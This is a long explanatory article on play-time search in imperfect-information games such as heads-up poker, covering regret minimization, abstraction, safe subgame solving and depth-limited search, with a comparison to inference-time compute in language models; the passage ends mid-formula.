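# Search at play time in imperfect-information games as a guide to inference scaling

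## What does a game program work out before play, and what during play?

A game program can work out a strategy for the whole game before play, then search during play for a better strategy for the situation it has reached. Strong chess programs depend on this play-time search. Poker programs mostly did without it until the mid-2010s, and became far stronger once their builders added it. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now face a similar choice between using more compute to build a model and letting the model use more on each answer. Some researchers therefore treat the history of computer poker as evidence about what language models gain by computing for longer.

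### Games with hidden cards

Chess is a perfect-information game because both players see the whole board and know every move so far. In an imperfect-information game, the players hide something from each other. Poker is the standard example, and researchers have studied heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em more than any other version. "Heads-up" means two players, and "no-limit" means players may bet any whole number of chips, up to all they have.

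Before each hand, one player puts in a forced bet, the big blind, and the other puts in half as much, the small blind. Each player receives two private cards. Five public cards then appear face up, first three together and then two one at a time. There are four rounds of betting, one before the public cards and one after each deal. A player who faces a bet can fold (give up the pot), call (match the bet) or raise it. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins.

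A poker player cannot tell apart situations that differ only in the opponent's cards, so a strategy has to treat them as one. Each group of such situations is a single decision point, called an information set, and is defined by the player's own cards, the public cards and the betting so far. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts about 6 × 10^161 information sets in the version of no-limit poker that research programs play, where the big blind is 100 chips and each player starts with 20,000. It puts chess at about 10^47 states.

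The poker number is a little misleading. Johanson also counted a version with a big blind of 2 chips and a stack of 400, which is the same number of big blinds, and found only about 10^48 decision points. The larger count is more than a hundred orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher because it includes distinctions such as a bet of 100 chips versus 101, few of which matter to good play.

### Strategies that no opponent can beat

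A predictable player can be exploited in games with hidden information. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses to anyone who notices, while one who picks each gesture with probability one third has no pattern to exploit. A strategy that chooses among several actions at random is called a mixed strategy. Poker also requires mixed strategies, because a player who never bluffs wins little with good cards, and one who always bluffs soon gets called.

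A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided the players take turns in each seat. But it ignores the opponent's weaknesses. Playing rock, paper and scissors one-third of the time each only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. This drawback is smaller in poker, where many mistakes lose the opponent money even against a player who doesn't try to exploit them.

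Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who built leading poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University, use exploitability to measure how far a strategy falls short of an equilibrium. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) defines it as exp(σ) = u(σ*) − u(σ, BR(σ)), where σ is the strategy under test, σ* is an equilibrium, BR(σ) is the best possible reply to σ, and u is the average winnings. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player stakes a dollar a round and plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best reply is always paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, so the player loses an average of 25 cents a round. An equilibrium player would break even on average, so the exploitability is 25 cents.

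Poker researchers measure both exploitability and winnings against a particular opponent in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb per hand). According to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand, the average of 1,000 in one seat and 500 in the other, and a professional aims to win at least 50.

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) treats a strategy as perfect for practical purposes if it loses less than 1 mbb (a thousandth of a big blind) per hand to an opponent who always makes the best possible reply. The threshold is based on an opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The standard deviation of one hand is about 5 big blinds, so the standard deviation of the average over that lifetime is 5/√61,000,000 big blinds, or 0.64 mbb.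 Multiplying by 1.64, the usual cut-off for a one-in-twenty event, gives about 1 mbb. A strategy that loses less than this per hand on average has at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing the lifetime ahead.

### How a program finds an equilibrium

Nearly all the strong poker programs of the 2010s were built with counterfactual regret minimization. The program starts by playing at random against itself. For every action at every decision point, it tracks the action's regret, which is how much better the program would have done by choosing that action, summed over all the games so far. It then plays each action with a probability proportional to its regret, ignoring negative totals.

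Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, work through two rounds of rock-paper-scissors at a dollar a round. The learner plays rock, the opponent plays paper, and the learner loses a dollar. Paper would have tied, one dollar better, and scissors would have won, two dollars better. So in the next round the learner plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If it draws scissors and the opponent plays rock, then rock would have been one dollar better and paper two.

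| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from round 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability in round 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret from round 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Running total | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability in round 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The probabilities swing from round to round, and an opponent who knew the learning rule could exploit them. The average of all the strategies along the way does settle down. If both players learn this way in a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Neller and Lanctot remark that people often mistakenly assume the last strategy is the one to keep.

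Poker adds a sequence of decisions. At each decision point, the algorithm weights the regret by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game there if the player were trying to reach it. The regret is called "counterfactual" because of this supposition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that leaving out the player's own probabilities lets the program keep learning about situations its current strategy rarely reaches.

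This computation needs memory, typically for two numbers per action at each decision point. Bowling and his colleagues did it for limit hold'em, a simpler variant with fixed bet sizes and about 10^13 decision points once equivalent hands are merged. The numbers would have filled 262 terabytes uncompressed, but the team compressed them to less than 11 and spread the work over 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. Their program, Cepheus, got below the 1 mbb threshold. For the no-limit game, Johanson put the memory requirement at about 10^138 yottabytes, where one yottabyte is a trillion terabytes.

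### Shrinking the game

The builders of no-limit poker programs solved a smaller game in place of the full one. *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) describes three stages: building a small game that resembles the large one, computing a near-equilibrium for it, and carrying that strategy back to the large game. The small game is called an abstraction, and the rough strategy computed for it is called a blueprint.

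There are two main ways to shrink poker. One is to allow only a few bet sizes. The other is to put similar hands in the same group and play them all alike. For Libratus, the program that beat four top professionals in 2017, Brown and Sandholm (2017) sorted the 2.4 billion possible card combinations of the last betting round into 1.25 million groups, nearly two thousand to a group. A king-high flush and a queen-high flush might well share one. (Libratus used this coarse version only as a starting point and computed a finer strategy during the hand.)

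A program that relies on its blueprint alone computes little during play. It finds the group that its hand belongs to, looks up the stored probabilities and draws an action at random. If the opponent makes a bet that the small game does not contain, the program must treat it as one of the sizes that the game does contain. Sandholm gives a rule for this that many leading teams adopted. If the bet x lies between known sizes A and B, all measured in pots, the program treats it as A with probability (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)), and otherwise as B. For example, if the known sizes are one and two pots, the program treats a bet of one and a half pots as a one-pot bet with probability 0.4.

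Sandholm called this translation step a significant weakness because it left even the best no-limit programs open to clever bet sizing. He also noted that a finer abstraction can produce a worse strategy, since a real opponent isn't confined to it. In practice, finer abstractions of hold'em tended to play better, and research groups kept making them bigger. In his 2026 lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*, Brown presents the yearly computer poker competition as a contest in this kind of scaling.

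The contest produced programs that beat other programs but could still be exploited. Moravčík and colleagues tested four abstraction-based programs, some of them top entrants in the 2016 competition, against a procedure that uses a program's probabilities to look for a profitable reply. All four lost more than 3,000 mbb per hand, four times what they would have lost by folding every time. Humans could also find some of the weaknesses. In 2015 the Carnegie Mellon program Claudico lost to professionals by 91 mbb per hand over 80,000 hands.

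### Who pays for the compute, and how often

Training compute is the computation that goes into a system before anyone uses it. Inference compute, often called test-time compute, is what the system uses to make one move or give one answer. A program that only looks up moves in its blueprint uses a lot of training compute and almost no inference compute.

Pluribus, a later program for six players, uses both a blueprint computed before play and search during play. Brown and Sandholm (2019) computed the blueprint in eight days on a single 64-core server. This took 12,400 core hours (one core hour is one processor core running for an hour) and would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. That is a one-time cost, equal to about 1.4 cents per hand over ten thousand hands, or about a hundredth of a cent per hand over a million. After the first betting round, however, Pluribus searches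 for a better strategy than the blueprint offers, which adds a computing cost to every hand.

Search during play also has to be fast enough for the other players. DeepStack, built by Moravčík's team, computes a new strategy every time it must act. To keep to human speed, the team limited the search to a few bet sizes. This cut the time to under five seconds on one graphics card, but the method lost its mathematical guarantee.

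Training compute is the arithmetic that sets a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it continues a text. Developers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. They pay for it before release, and pay on that scale again only for further training or a new model. Inference compute is the arithmetic behind each answer. The company that runs the model pays for it with every question, so the bill grows with the number of users and the length of the computation. The company recovers the money through subscriptions or a price per use. For years inference cost little, while training costs were rising fast. Brown puts the cost of a ChatGPT query without reasoning in that period at less than a penny. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, cost much more per query.

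More training improves every later answer, and all users share the cost. A customer with one hard problem can instead buy a lot of extra inference to improve that one answer, without waiting for a new model.

### The claim from poker

The comparison between poker and language models comes mainly from Noam Brown. In Imbue's 2023 interview *Noam Brown, FAIR*, given while he worked at Meta's AI laboratory, he observed that researchers were scaling up training but the cost of running a language model stayed fixed. He expected "huge, huge gains" if someone found a way to use extra computation at inference time. He added that language models would need a general method, because the ones that had worked in poker and Go were specific to those games.

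Brown then moved to OpenAI and worked on o1, its first reasoning model. In his 2026 slides, he goes from the poker programs through Go to language models, and presents reasoning models as a way to scale inference as well as training. In The Transcript Desk's interview *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, he says that the field still underestimates inference compute. His comparison between game programs and reasoning models is worth taking seriously because he has built both, though he also works for a company that sells reasoning models.

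The weak form of the claim is only that a language model does better when it computes for longer. The strong form is about how large the gain is. Brown has said that a few seconds of search in poker helped as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training, and Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, in its notes on an interview with him, equates one unit of inference compute with a model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. The second figure comes from a podcast summary and should carry little weight by itself. If anything close to it holds across the tasks people care about, a modest model with a large inference budget could match one that nobody can yet afford to train. But poker has exact rules, a payoff for every finished hand and an equilibrium to aim at, and most questions people ask a language model have none of these.

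## Why can a poker program not look ahead as a chess program does?

A chess program can ignore how the game reached its present position and every line of play left behind, because the best move depends only on where the pieces stand and what can follow. The part of a game that follows from a given point is called a subgame, and a chess program can solve each subgame separately. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) compares two games to show how much this helps. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 states, and researchers had solved it by 2007. Limit hold'em has fewer, about 9 × 10^17, but nobody had solved it when the paper was written, mainly because nobody knew how to split it into independent parts.

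A poker program cannot look ahead as a chess program does because the cards are hidden. The right play with one hand depends on how the player would play other hands, and on what the opponent could have done earlier. Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, give the example of a player who bets every good hand and only calls with the bad ones. Each decision looks sensible alone, but the opponent can tell from the pattern whether the player's hand is good.

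### Coin Toss

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem using a small game called Coin Toss. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only one player, the owner, sees it. The owner can sell the coin or play on. Selling earns the owner 50 cents on average if the coin is heads and loses 50 cents if it is tails. If the owner plays on, the other player guesses which side came up. The owner loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong. The guesser can also forfeit, which gives the owner a dollar and is never a good idea. Whatever one player wins, the other loses.

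If the guesser always says heads, the owner sells heads for 50 cents and plays on with tails for a dollar, averaging 75 cents. If the guesser always says tails, the owner plays on with heads for a dollar and pays 50 cents to sell tails, averaging 25 cents. The guesser does best by saying heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. Playing on with heads then wins the owner a dollar 75% of the time and loses a dollar 25% of the time, an average gain of 50 cents. Playing on with tails loses 50 cents on average. Selling gives the same amounts, so the owner averages zero either way. The guesser can't hold the owner below zero, because the owner can average zero by always selling.

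If the selling prices are swapped, so that selling costs the owner 50 cents on heads and brings in 50 cents on tails, the guesser's best strategy becomes saying heads 75% of the time and tails 25%. The guesser still has the same choices and payoffs after the owner plays on. A program that searched forward from the guess would therefore find the same subgame in both versions, and could not work out which strategy is right however far it looked ahead. The right strategy depends on the selling prices, which belong to a branch that the game never entered. In poker, the counterpart is an option the opponent passed up earlier, such as checking when they made a large bet.

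### Searching as if the opponent had followed the blueprint

A blueprint gives a program some information about the other branches, and the simplest way to use that information is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. Brown and Sandholm try this on a deliberately poor blueprint for Coin Toss. The owner in this blueprint plays on three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. The guesser says heads half the time, says tails a quarter of the time and forfeits the rest. An owner who knew the guesser's strategy would sell heads, play on with tails and average 50 cents. Since the owner gets nothing at equilibrium, the exploitability of the guesser's blueprint is 50 cents.

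If the owner has followed the blueprint, then after playing on the coin is heads with probability (3/4) / (3/4 + 1/2), or 60%, so the guesser's best reply is always to say heads. But the owner can depart from the blueprint. An owner who sells heads and plays on only with tails now averages 75 cents, so the search has made the guesser 50% more exploitable than before. Researchers call this method unsafe solving.

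A chess-style search in poker treats a guess about the opponent's behavior as a fact, and the best reply to fixed odds is usually a single, predictable action. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins one point if both show heads and two if both show tails. At equilibrium both players show heads two thirds of the time. If the first player searches and puts the chance that the second shows heads slightly above two thirds, the first will always show heads; if slightly below, always tails. At exactly two thirds every strategy does equally well, so nothing in the search favors the equilibrium one.

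Even a perfect blueprint doesn't make unsafe solving reliable. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) prove this in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the second player moves after the first but without seeing the first player's choice. If the solver assumes the first player picks each gesture a third of the time, every reply averages zero, so it may return "always rock". That strategy loses every round to a first player who switches to paper.

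In poker, however, unsafe solving often works. Ganzfried and Sandholm used it on the last betting round and did significantly better against the strongest programs from the 2013 computer poker competition. They explain that an opponent who still has many decisions to make in the subgame can punish a bad strategy there, so the solver avoids it. In rock-paper-scissors the first player has no moves left in the subgame, so the solver never has to account for that player changing strategy. Unsafe solving doesn't always help in poker, though. It lowered exploitability in most of Brown and Sandholm's tests, but raised it from 41 to 397 mbb per hand in one.

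### Giving the opponent a way out

Burch and colleagues found a way to search without guessing how the opponent has played. Their method, called re-solving, first calculates how much the opponent could win from the current point with the best possible reply to the blueprint, for each hand the opponent might hold. In Coin Toss, that amount is zero if the coin's owner has heads and 50 cents if the owner has tails.

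The program then builds an enlarged version of the subgame. Chance deals the opponent a hand, using only the probabilities of the cards and of the program's own earlier moves. The opponent chooses whether to leave with the amount just worked out or play the subgame. The program computes an equilibrium of this enlarged game and plays its own strategy from that equilibrium in the real game.

This can't leave the program worse off than the blueprint would. In the enlarged game the opponent can always leave, so the opponent gets at least the opt-out payoff with every hand. The program can always play the blueprint, so the opponent gets no more than that either. At equilibrium, then, entering the subgame is worth no more than the opt-out payoff with any hand. And if no hand does better than it did against the blueprint, no change of plan earlier in the game can gain from the new strategy. Write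 σ for the blueprint, and σ′ for the strategy that uses the new solution in the subgame and the blueprint everywhere else. The safety theorem is then

exp(σ′) ≤ exp(σ)

The theorem guarantees that the new strategy loses no more to a perfect opponent than the blueprint does. It holds for two-player zero-sum games and assumes that the program solves the enlarged game exactly. If the program runs out of time, its strategy can lose slightly more than the blueprint. Kubicek and colleagues tried a form of re-solving that trains a neural network during play, and in two of three small games it slightly raised the exploitability of blueprints that were already strong. They suspect that the solving stopped too early and that the network's estimates were noisy.

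Re-solving also guarantees only that the new strategy is no worse than the blueprint, not that it is better. Let h be the probability that the guesser says heads, and t the probability of tails. An owner who plays on with heads loses a dollar if the guesser says heads and wins one otherwise, for an average of 1 − 2h dollars. This must not exceed the opt-out payoff of zero, so h must be at least 1/2. Similarly, the opt-out payoff of 50 cents for tails means that t must be at least 1/4. Re-solving therefore rules out always saying heads, which breaks the second condition. But the blueprint meets both conditions, so re-solving may return it unchanged, with its pointless forfeits. Burch and colleagues mainly wanted to save memory. A program could discard its strategy for a subgame, keep only the opponent's values, and rebuild an equally good strategy when needed. Moravčík and colleagues explain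 that DeepStack uses the same idea, carrying bounds on the opponent's values from one decision to the next and re-solving within them.

### Improving on the blueprint

Re-solving only ensures that the new strategy does no worse than the blueprint against any of the opponent's hands. *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games* (Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) introduced maxmargin, a method that tries to improve on the blueprint. A hand's margin is how much less the opponent can win with it against the new strategy than against the blueprint. Re-solving keeps every margin from falling below zero, while maxmargin makes the smallest margin as large as possible. In Coin Toss, if the guesser says heads with probability h and tails with probability t, the margins are 2h − 1 for heads and 2t − 1/2 for tails. The smaller margin is largest when the two are equal, at h = 5/8 and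 t = 3/8, and the owner's best average then falls from 50 cents to 37.5.

Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) show in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* that re-solving can beat maxmargin, which researchers had for years considered strictly better. Re-solving usually allows many solutions, and some of them can beat every solution that maxmargin allows. In Coin Toss, for example, re-solving permits an even split between heads and tails, which holds the owner to 25 cents. To pick out a good solution, they solve the enlarged game as if the opponent sometimes entered the subgame by mistake, with each hand as often as the blueprint suggests. The result is still safe, and in small benchmark games it had lower exploitability than ordinary solutions, in some cases by half or more.

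Brown and Sandholm's own improvement, reach solving, uses what the opponent gave up to reach the subgame. An owner who plays on with heads against the blueprint gets nothing on average, but could have sold for 50 cents. They call the difference a gift. The guesser can let heads earn up to 50 cents in the subgame, because the owner would still have no reason to prefer playing on, and can use that freedom to guard against tails. Reach solving adds the gift to the opt-out payoff. If the selling prices are fixed, the payoff for heads rises from zero to 50 cents, and maxmargin with the new payoffs gives the even split.

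A program that searches whichever subgame it reaches has in effect changed its strategy in all of them, so it can't use the whole gift in each one. Suppose that playing on leads, by a public coin flip, to one of two identical guessing games, and that the blueprint guesses evenly in both. If the program changes its strategy in only one game, it can safely guess tails every time there. An owner with heads then wins a dollar in that game and breaks even on average in the other, so playing on is worth 50 cents, no more than selling. But if the program reasons the same way in both games, playing on with heads is worth a dollar, which is more than selling. The program therefore has to divide the gift between the subgames. Its search in the selling branch might also lower the selling price and shrink the gift, so Brown and Sandholm's strongest theorem counts only the minimum size the gift is sure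 to have.

Reach solving still misses the best strategy in Coin Toss, because its payoff for tails comes from a blueprint that plays badly against tails. Suppose instead that the program knew what each side is worth to the owner when both players play perfectly: plus 50 cents for heads and minus 50 for tails. With those as the opt-out payoffs, h must be at least 1/4 and t at least 3/4, and only one strategy meets both conditions: heads with probability 1/4 and tails with probability 3/4. (Section 5 of Brown and Sandholm's paper prints these two probabilities the wrong way round.)

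| How the guesser chooses | Heads | Tails | Forfeit | Owner's best average, in cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 50 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Re-solving | 1/2 or more | 1/4 or more | 1/4 or less | 25 to 50 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Reach solving with maxmargin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 25 |
| Opt-out payoffs from perfect play | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

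A real program doesn't know the values of perfect play, but it can estimate them from its blueprint, and Brown and Sandholm found that even a crude blueprint gives good estimates. They solved a shortened form of hold'em and an abstraction 0.02% of its size. The strategies from the abstraction were poor, because a perfect opponent could beat one player's by 112 mbb per hand and the other's by 21. But the abstraction gave an estimate of 35 mbb per hand for the second player's winnings under perfect play, close to the true figure of about 37.

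A program that uses estimates is no longer guaranteed to do no worse than the blueprint. Instead, if no estimate is off by more than Δ, maxmargin's exploitability is guaranteed to be at most 2Δ above the lowest that any change confined to the subgames could reach. This guarantee is more useful when the estimates are good and the blueprint is bad, as is usual in a large game. In all but one of Brown and Sandholm's tests with grouped cards, estimated payoffs gave lower exploitability than strictly safe re-solving or maxmargin.

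### Solving again after an unexpected bet

Search also deals with bets that the blueprint doesn't contain. Ganzfried and Sandholm work out how badly a program can go wrong if it rounds such a bet to a known size. Suppose the pot holds 5,000 chips, each player has 17,500 left, and the opponent bets 10,000. A program that rounds the bet to 5,000 and calls then plays the rest of the hand as if the pot were 15,000 and each player had 12,500 left, when the pot is actually 25,000 and each player has 7,500 left.

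Brown and Sandholm's alternative is nested solving. When the opponent makes a bet outside the abstraction, the program builds the subgame that follows that exact bet, solves it, and adds the solution to its blueprint. If the opponent makes another unexpected bet later in the hand, the program repeats the process from the enlarged blueprint. For the opt-out payoffs, the program estimates what each of the opponent's hands was worth just before the bet, using only the bets in the abstraction. This works because a few well-chosen bet sizes usually capture nearly all of a hand's value, so a bet left out of the abstraction is seldom much better than the best one in it.

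Unsafe solving can't start at an unexpected bet, because the blueprint gives no probability that the opponent would make it. The program has to go back to the decision before the bet and recompute its replies to every bet size, which takes longer. If the unexpected bet is the first of the hand, the program has to solve the whole game again.

Brown and Sandholm tested these methods in a version of hold'em with two betting rounds and three public cards. One player could bet half the pot, three quarters of it or all of it. The other had a strategy for a smaller game without the three-quarter bet, and had to respond when the first player made that bet. They grouped no cards together, so the experiment mainly tested the effect of the missing bet size. With the usual rounding rule, the second player's exploitability was 1,465 mbb per hand, nearly twice what a hold'em player loses by folding every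 hand. It was 150 with re-solving, 148 with unsafe solving, 122 with maxmargin alone, and 119 with reach solving and maxmargin combined.

Which solving method the program used therefore mattered much less than whether it solved at all. The test involved one missing bet size in a small game, but full no-limit hold'em allows thousands of sizes, so a program that rounds bets meets the same problem constantly. Libratus computed a new solution when it reached the third betting round and again after every later bet by its opponent. To do this earlier in the hand, when far more cards and bets are still to come, a program has to stop its search before the end of the game.

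### When the players' knowledge is harder to list

These methods need a list of every situation that might matter, including the hands the opponent might hold, the hands the opponent thinks the program might hold, and so on without end. The resulting set is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the true situation is in it, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. In two-player hold'em the set is small because the betting is public and only the private cards are hidden. There are at most about 1.6 million ways to deal two cards to each player.

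The common-knowledge set can be much larger in other games. In dark chess, also called Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) estimate that the set can reach 10^18 positions. They show two positions that look nothing alike but are connected by nine levels of "I think that you think".

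An earlier method, from *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021), avoids listing this set. It keeps only the positions consistent with what the program has seen, and fixes the program's strategy everywhere else to the blueprint. This makes search feasible but loses the safety guarantee. In the paper's counterexample, the program draws a number from 1 to 100 that the opponent can't see. Each player then shows heads or tails, and the opponent wins if they match. Suppose the blueprint shows heads 52% of the time, whatever the number. When the program searches after drawing 37, its play with the other 99 numbers stays fixed at slightly too many heads, so it switches to tails to compensate. It does the same with every other number, so it always shows tails and loses every time to an opponent who shows tails.

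When Zhang and Sandholm tested the method on a game of this kind, it raised exploitability more than sevenfold. It lowered exploitability in all nine of the other small games and variants they tried, including simple forms of poker and liar's dice, even though they had built the blueprints to contain the kind of systematic error that leads to such increases. They also give ways to restore safety. For example, a program can write each solution into its blueprint and use it only in later games. This works because the opponent can no longer choose, during the current game, which part of the strategy changes.

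## How can the search stop before the end of the game?

When Libratus searched, it searched to the end of the hand. That took too much computation in the first two betting rounds, so there it looked up a detailed strategy that had taken millions of core hours to compute. A chess program looks several moves ahead, stops, and estimates from the board who is winning. A poker program that could do the same could search from the first bet. According to Moravčík and colleagues, stopping after four actions cuts the search at the start of a no-limit hand from about 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17. The difficulty is choosing what value to use at the stopping point, because a poker position has no value of its own.

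### Rock-paper-scissors with double stakes

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which wins and losses involving scissors count two points instead of one. The first player picks a gesture, and the second player then picks without having seen it. At equilibrium, both play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

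Against an opponent who plays this way, rock ties 40% of the time, loses one point 40% of the time and wins two points 20% of the time, so it averages zero. Paper and scissors also average zero. A chess-style program that looked one move ahead and used these values would score all three moves equally. Its scores would not favor the 40/40/20 mix over playing scissors every time, which loses two points a round to an opponent who notices and plays rock.

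More accurate values wouldn't help, because the zeros are exactly right. But they hold only while the second player sticks to 40/40/20. If the first player chose rock too often, the second would switch to paper, and rock would then be worth minus one. In a game with hidden information, the value of an action can depend on how often the player chooses it. *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2020) gives a poker example in which a player holds the second-strongest hand and the opponent the third-strongest. The position is worth a great deal if the player knows this, but a player who thinks the opponent has the strongest hand may fold and lose money.

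### Letting the opponent choose how to play on

When the search stops, Brown, Sandholm and Amos let the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game, called continuations. A position where the search stops then has one value for each continuation and is called a multi-valued state.

In the example, the second player's simplest continuations are to play one gesture every time. The first player's points are:

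| First player's gesture | Second player always plays rock | Second player always plays paper | Second player always plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the first player plays rock with probability r, paper with probability p and scissors with probability s. The first player averages p − 2s against constant rock, 2s − r against constant paper and 2r − 2p against constant scissors. The second player will choose the move that gives the first player the lowest average, so the first player breaks even only if none of the three is negative. That requires p ≥ 2s ≥ r ≥ p, so r, p and 2s must be equal. Since the probabilities add up to one, the first player must play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

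The opponent has to make the same choice in all positions it cannot tell apart. If the second player could answer each gesture separately, the search would value rock at −1 and paper and scissors at −2, and the program would play rock every time.

Stopping early saves no computation in this small game, because the second player has only one move left. In poker, a continuation covers every later card and bet, but the search needs only its average result, which the program can estimate beforehand or by playing out a few sample hands. Brown and colleagues prove that the search finds part of an equilibrium strategy if the program has played an equilibrium strategy so far and knows how every deterministic continuation would fare against that strategy. If the search starts partway through a hand, it must also respect the opt-out payoffs that make subgame solving safe.

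A real program can't meet these conditions. It uses its blueprint in place of the unknown equilibrium and offers the opponent only a few continuations. Leaving out an important one can make the resulting strategy much weaker. If the second player in the example may choose only constant rock or constant paper, the search returns 80% paper and 20% scissors, which loses 1.6 points a round on average to constant scissors.

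One of the two ways Brown and colleagues generate continuations is to bias the blueprint. They multiply the blueprint's probability of folding by ten and rescale the rest, then make one similar version that favors calling and another that favors raising. With the original blueprint, that gives four continuations. If the blueprint were an exact equilibrium, each biased version would do as well as the original against the other player's blueprint, so an opponent could reasonably play it. In the example, the search again finds 40/40/20 if the second player can choose between 40/40/20 and three versions of it, each favoring one gesture.

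The other way starts with the blueprint as the only continuation. The program solves the shortened game, computes an approximate best reply to the solution, adds that reply to the list and solves again. Each reply takes fairly little computation because the other player's strategy is fixed, so only one player has decisions to make. Brown and colleagues built ten continuations for the first betting round like this. Because a real blueprint has flaws, some of these replies beat it, and a program that faced them would play too cautiously. The team therefore lowered the values of those replies until they did no better than the blueprint.

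Even a short list of continuations gives the opponent many possible strategies, because the opponent chooses separately at each decision point where the search stops. With ten continuations at each of a hundred such points, there are 10^100 combinations.

Brown and colleagues tested how many values a position needs in the two-round form of hold'em, which is small enough for them to compute exploitability exactly. Again the second player's strategy lacked a reply to a bet of three quarters of the pot. The program searched to the end of the first betting round, where it used the average of the stored values for half-pot and full-pot bets. After the three public cards came, it solved the rest of the hand with safe methods.

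With one value per position, the program was more exploitable than if it had rounded the bet to a known size. With more values, it was much less exploitable than with rounding. With 16, it was almost as hard to exploit as if the three-quarter bet had been in the abstraction from the start. A search to the end of the hand would have been slightly better, but its subgame would have been about 10,000 times larger.

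The test covers one bet in a short game. Nobody can compute exploitability for full no-limit hold'em, so the evidence for that game comes from matches. Modicum, the team's program, beat two strong programs that played from stored strategies, while a version of Modicum that used one value per position beat neither.

### Attaching the value to what players believe

Another solution keeps a single value but makes it depend on more than the position. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a simple card game. Each of two players gets one card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise. Now suppose that only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces their probability of folding, calling or raising with each of the 52 possible cards, and the referee picks an action using the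 probabilities for the card the player really has.

The two games are strategically the same if the players know each other's strategies, but the second has no private information. After every action, everyone can work out the probability that each player holds each card. These 104 probabilities and the public actions form a public belief state. In a two-player zero-sum game, each public belief state has a single value, as a chess position does.

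In rock-paper-scissors with double stakes, the belief state after the first move consists of the probabilities r, p and s. Its value to the first player is the lowest of the three averages worked out above, because the second player will choose the best reply. That value is −1 for constant rock, −1/3 for an even split and zero for 40/40/20. It is negative for every mix other than 40/40/20, so a program that looks one move ahead and compares belief states finds the equilibrium.

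*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes two ways to choose the wrong inputs for a value network in poker. A network that takes in only the public actions estimates a quantity with no definite value. One that takes in a player's actual card evaluates a position that the opponent can't react to, since the opponent can't see the card.

### DeepStack

Moravčík and colleagues built DeepStack around values of this kind. Between decisions, it stores two lists. The first gives the probability that it would hold each possible hand, given how it has played (its range). The second gives the limit that re-solving needs for each hand the opponent might have. After each search, DeepStack plays one action from the solution and discards the strategy.

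DeepStack updates both lists as the hand goes on. After its own action, it adjusts its range by Bayes' rule and takes new limits from the solution. After a new public card, it removes hands that have become impossible and uses the limits computed for that card. After the opponent acts, it changes neither list, so it never has to translate an unexpected bet into one it knows.

In the first two betting rounds, DeepStack usually searches to the end of the round, then uses a neural network to estimate what every hand is worth to each player. The network's input is the pot size and both players' ranges, encoded according to the public cards. To keep this input manageable, the team sorted hands into 1,000 groups, which reduces it to 2,001 numbers. The solver, a form of counterfactual regret minimization, changes both players' strategies on every pass. This also changes their ranges, so DeepStack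 has to call the network again at every stopping point on every pass.

Moravčík's team trained the networks from the end of the game backward. They generated ten million random situations with four public cards showing and solved each one, which took more than 175 core years. They used the resulting network's values to solve another million situations with three public cards, then trained the network for the earlier round on those solutions. The ranges in the training situations were random because the solver passes through many odd ranges on its way to a solution. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues compare training on random situations to learning Go from stones placed on the board at random. Their own program, ReBeL, learns from situations that come up when it plays itself.

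The method comes with a guarantee. If the network's error is always below ε and the solver makes T passes, then

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

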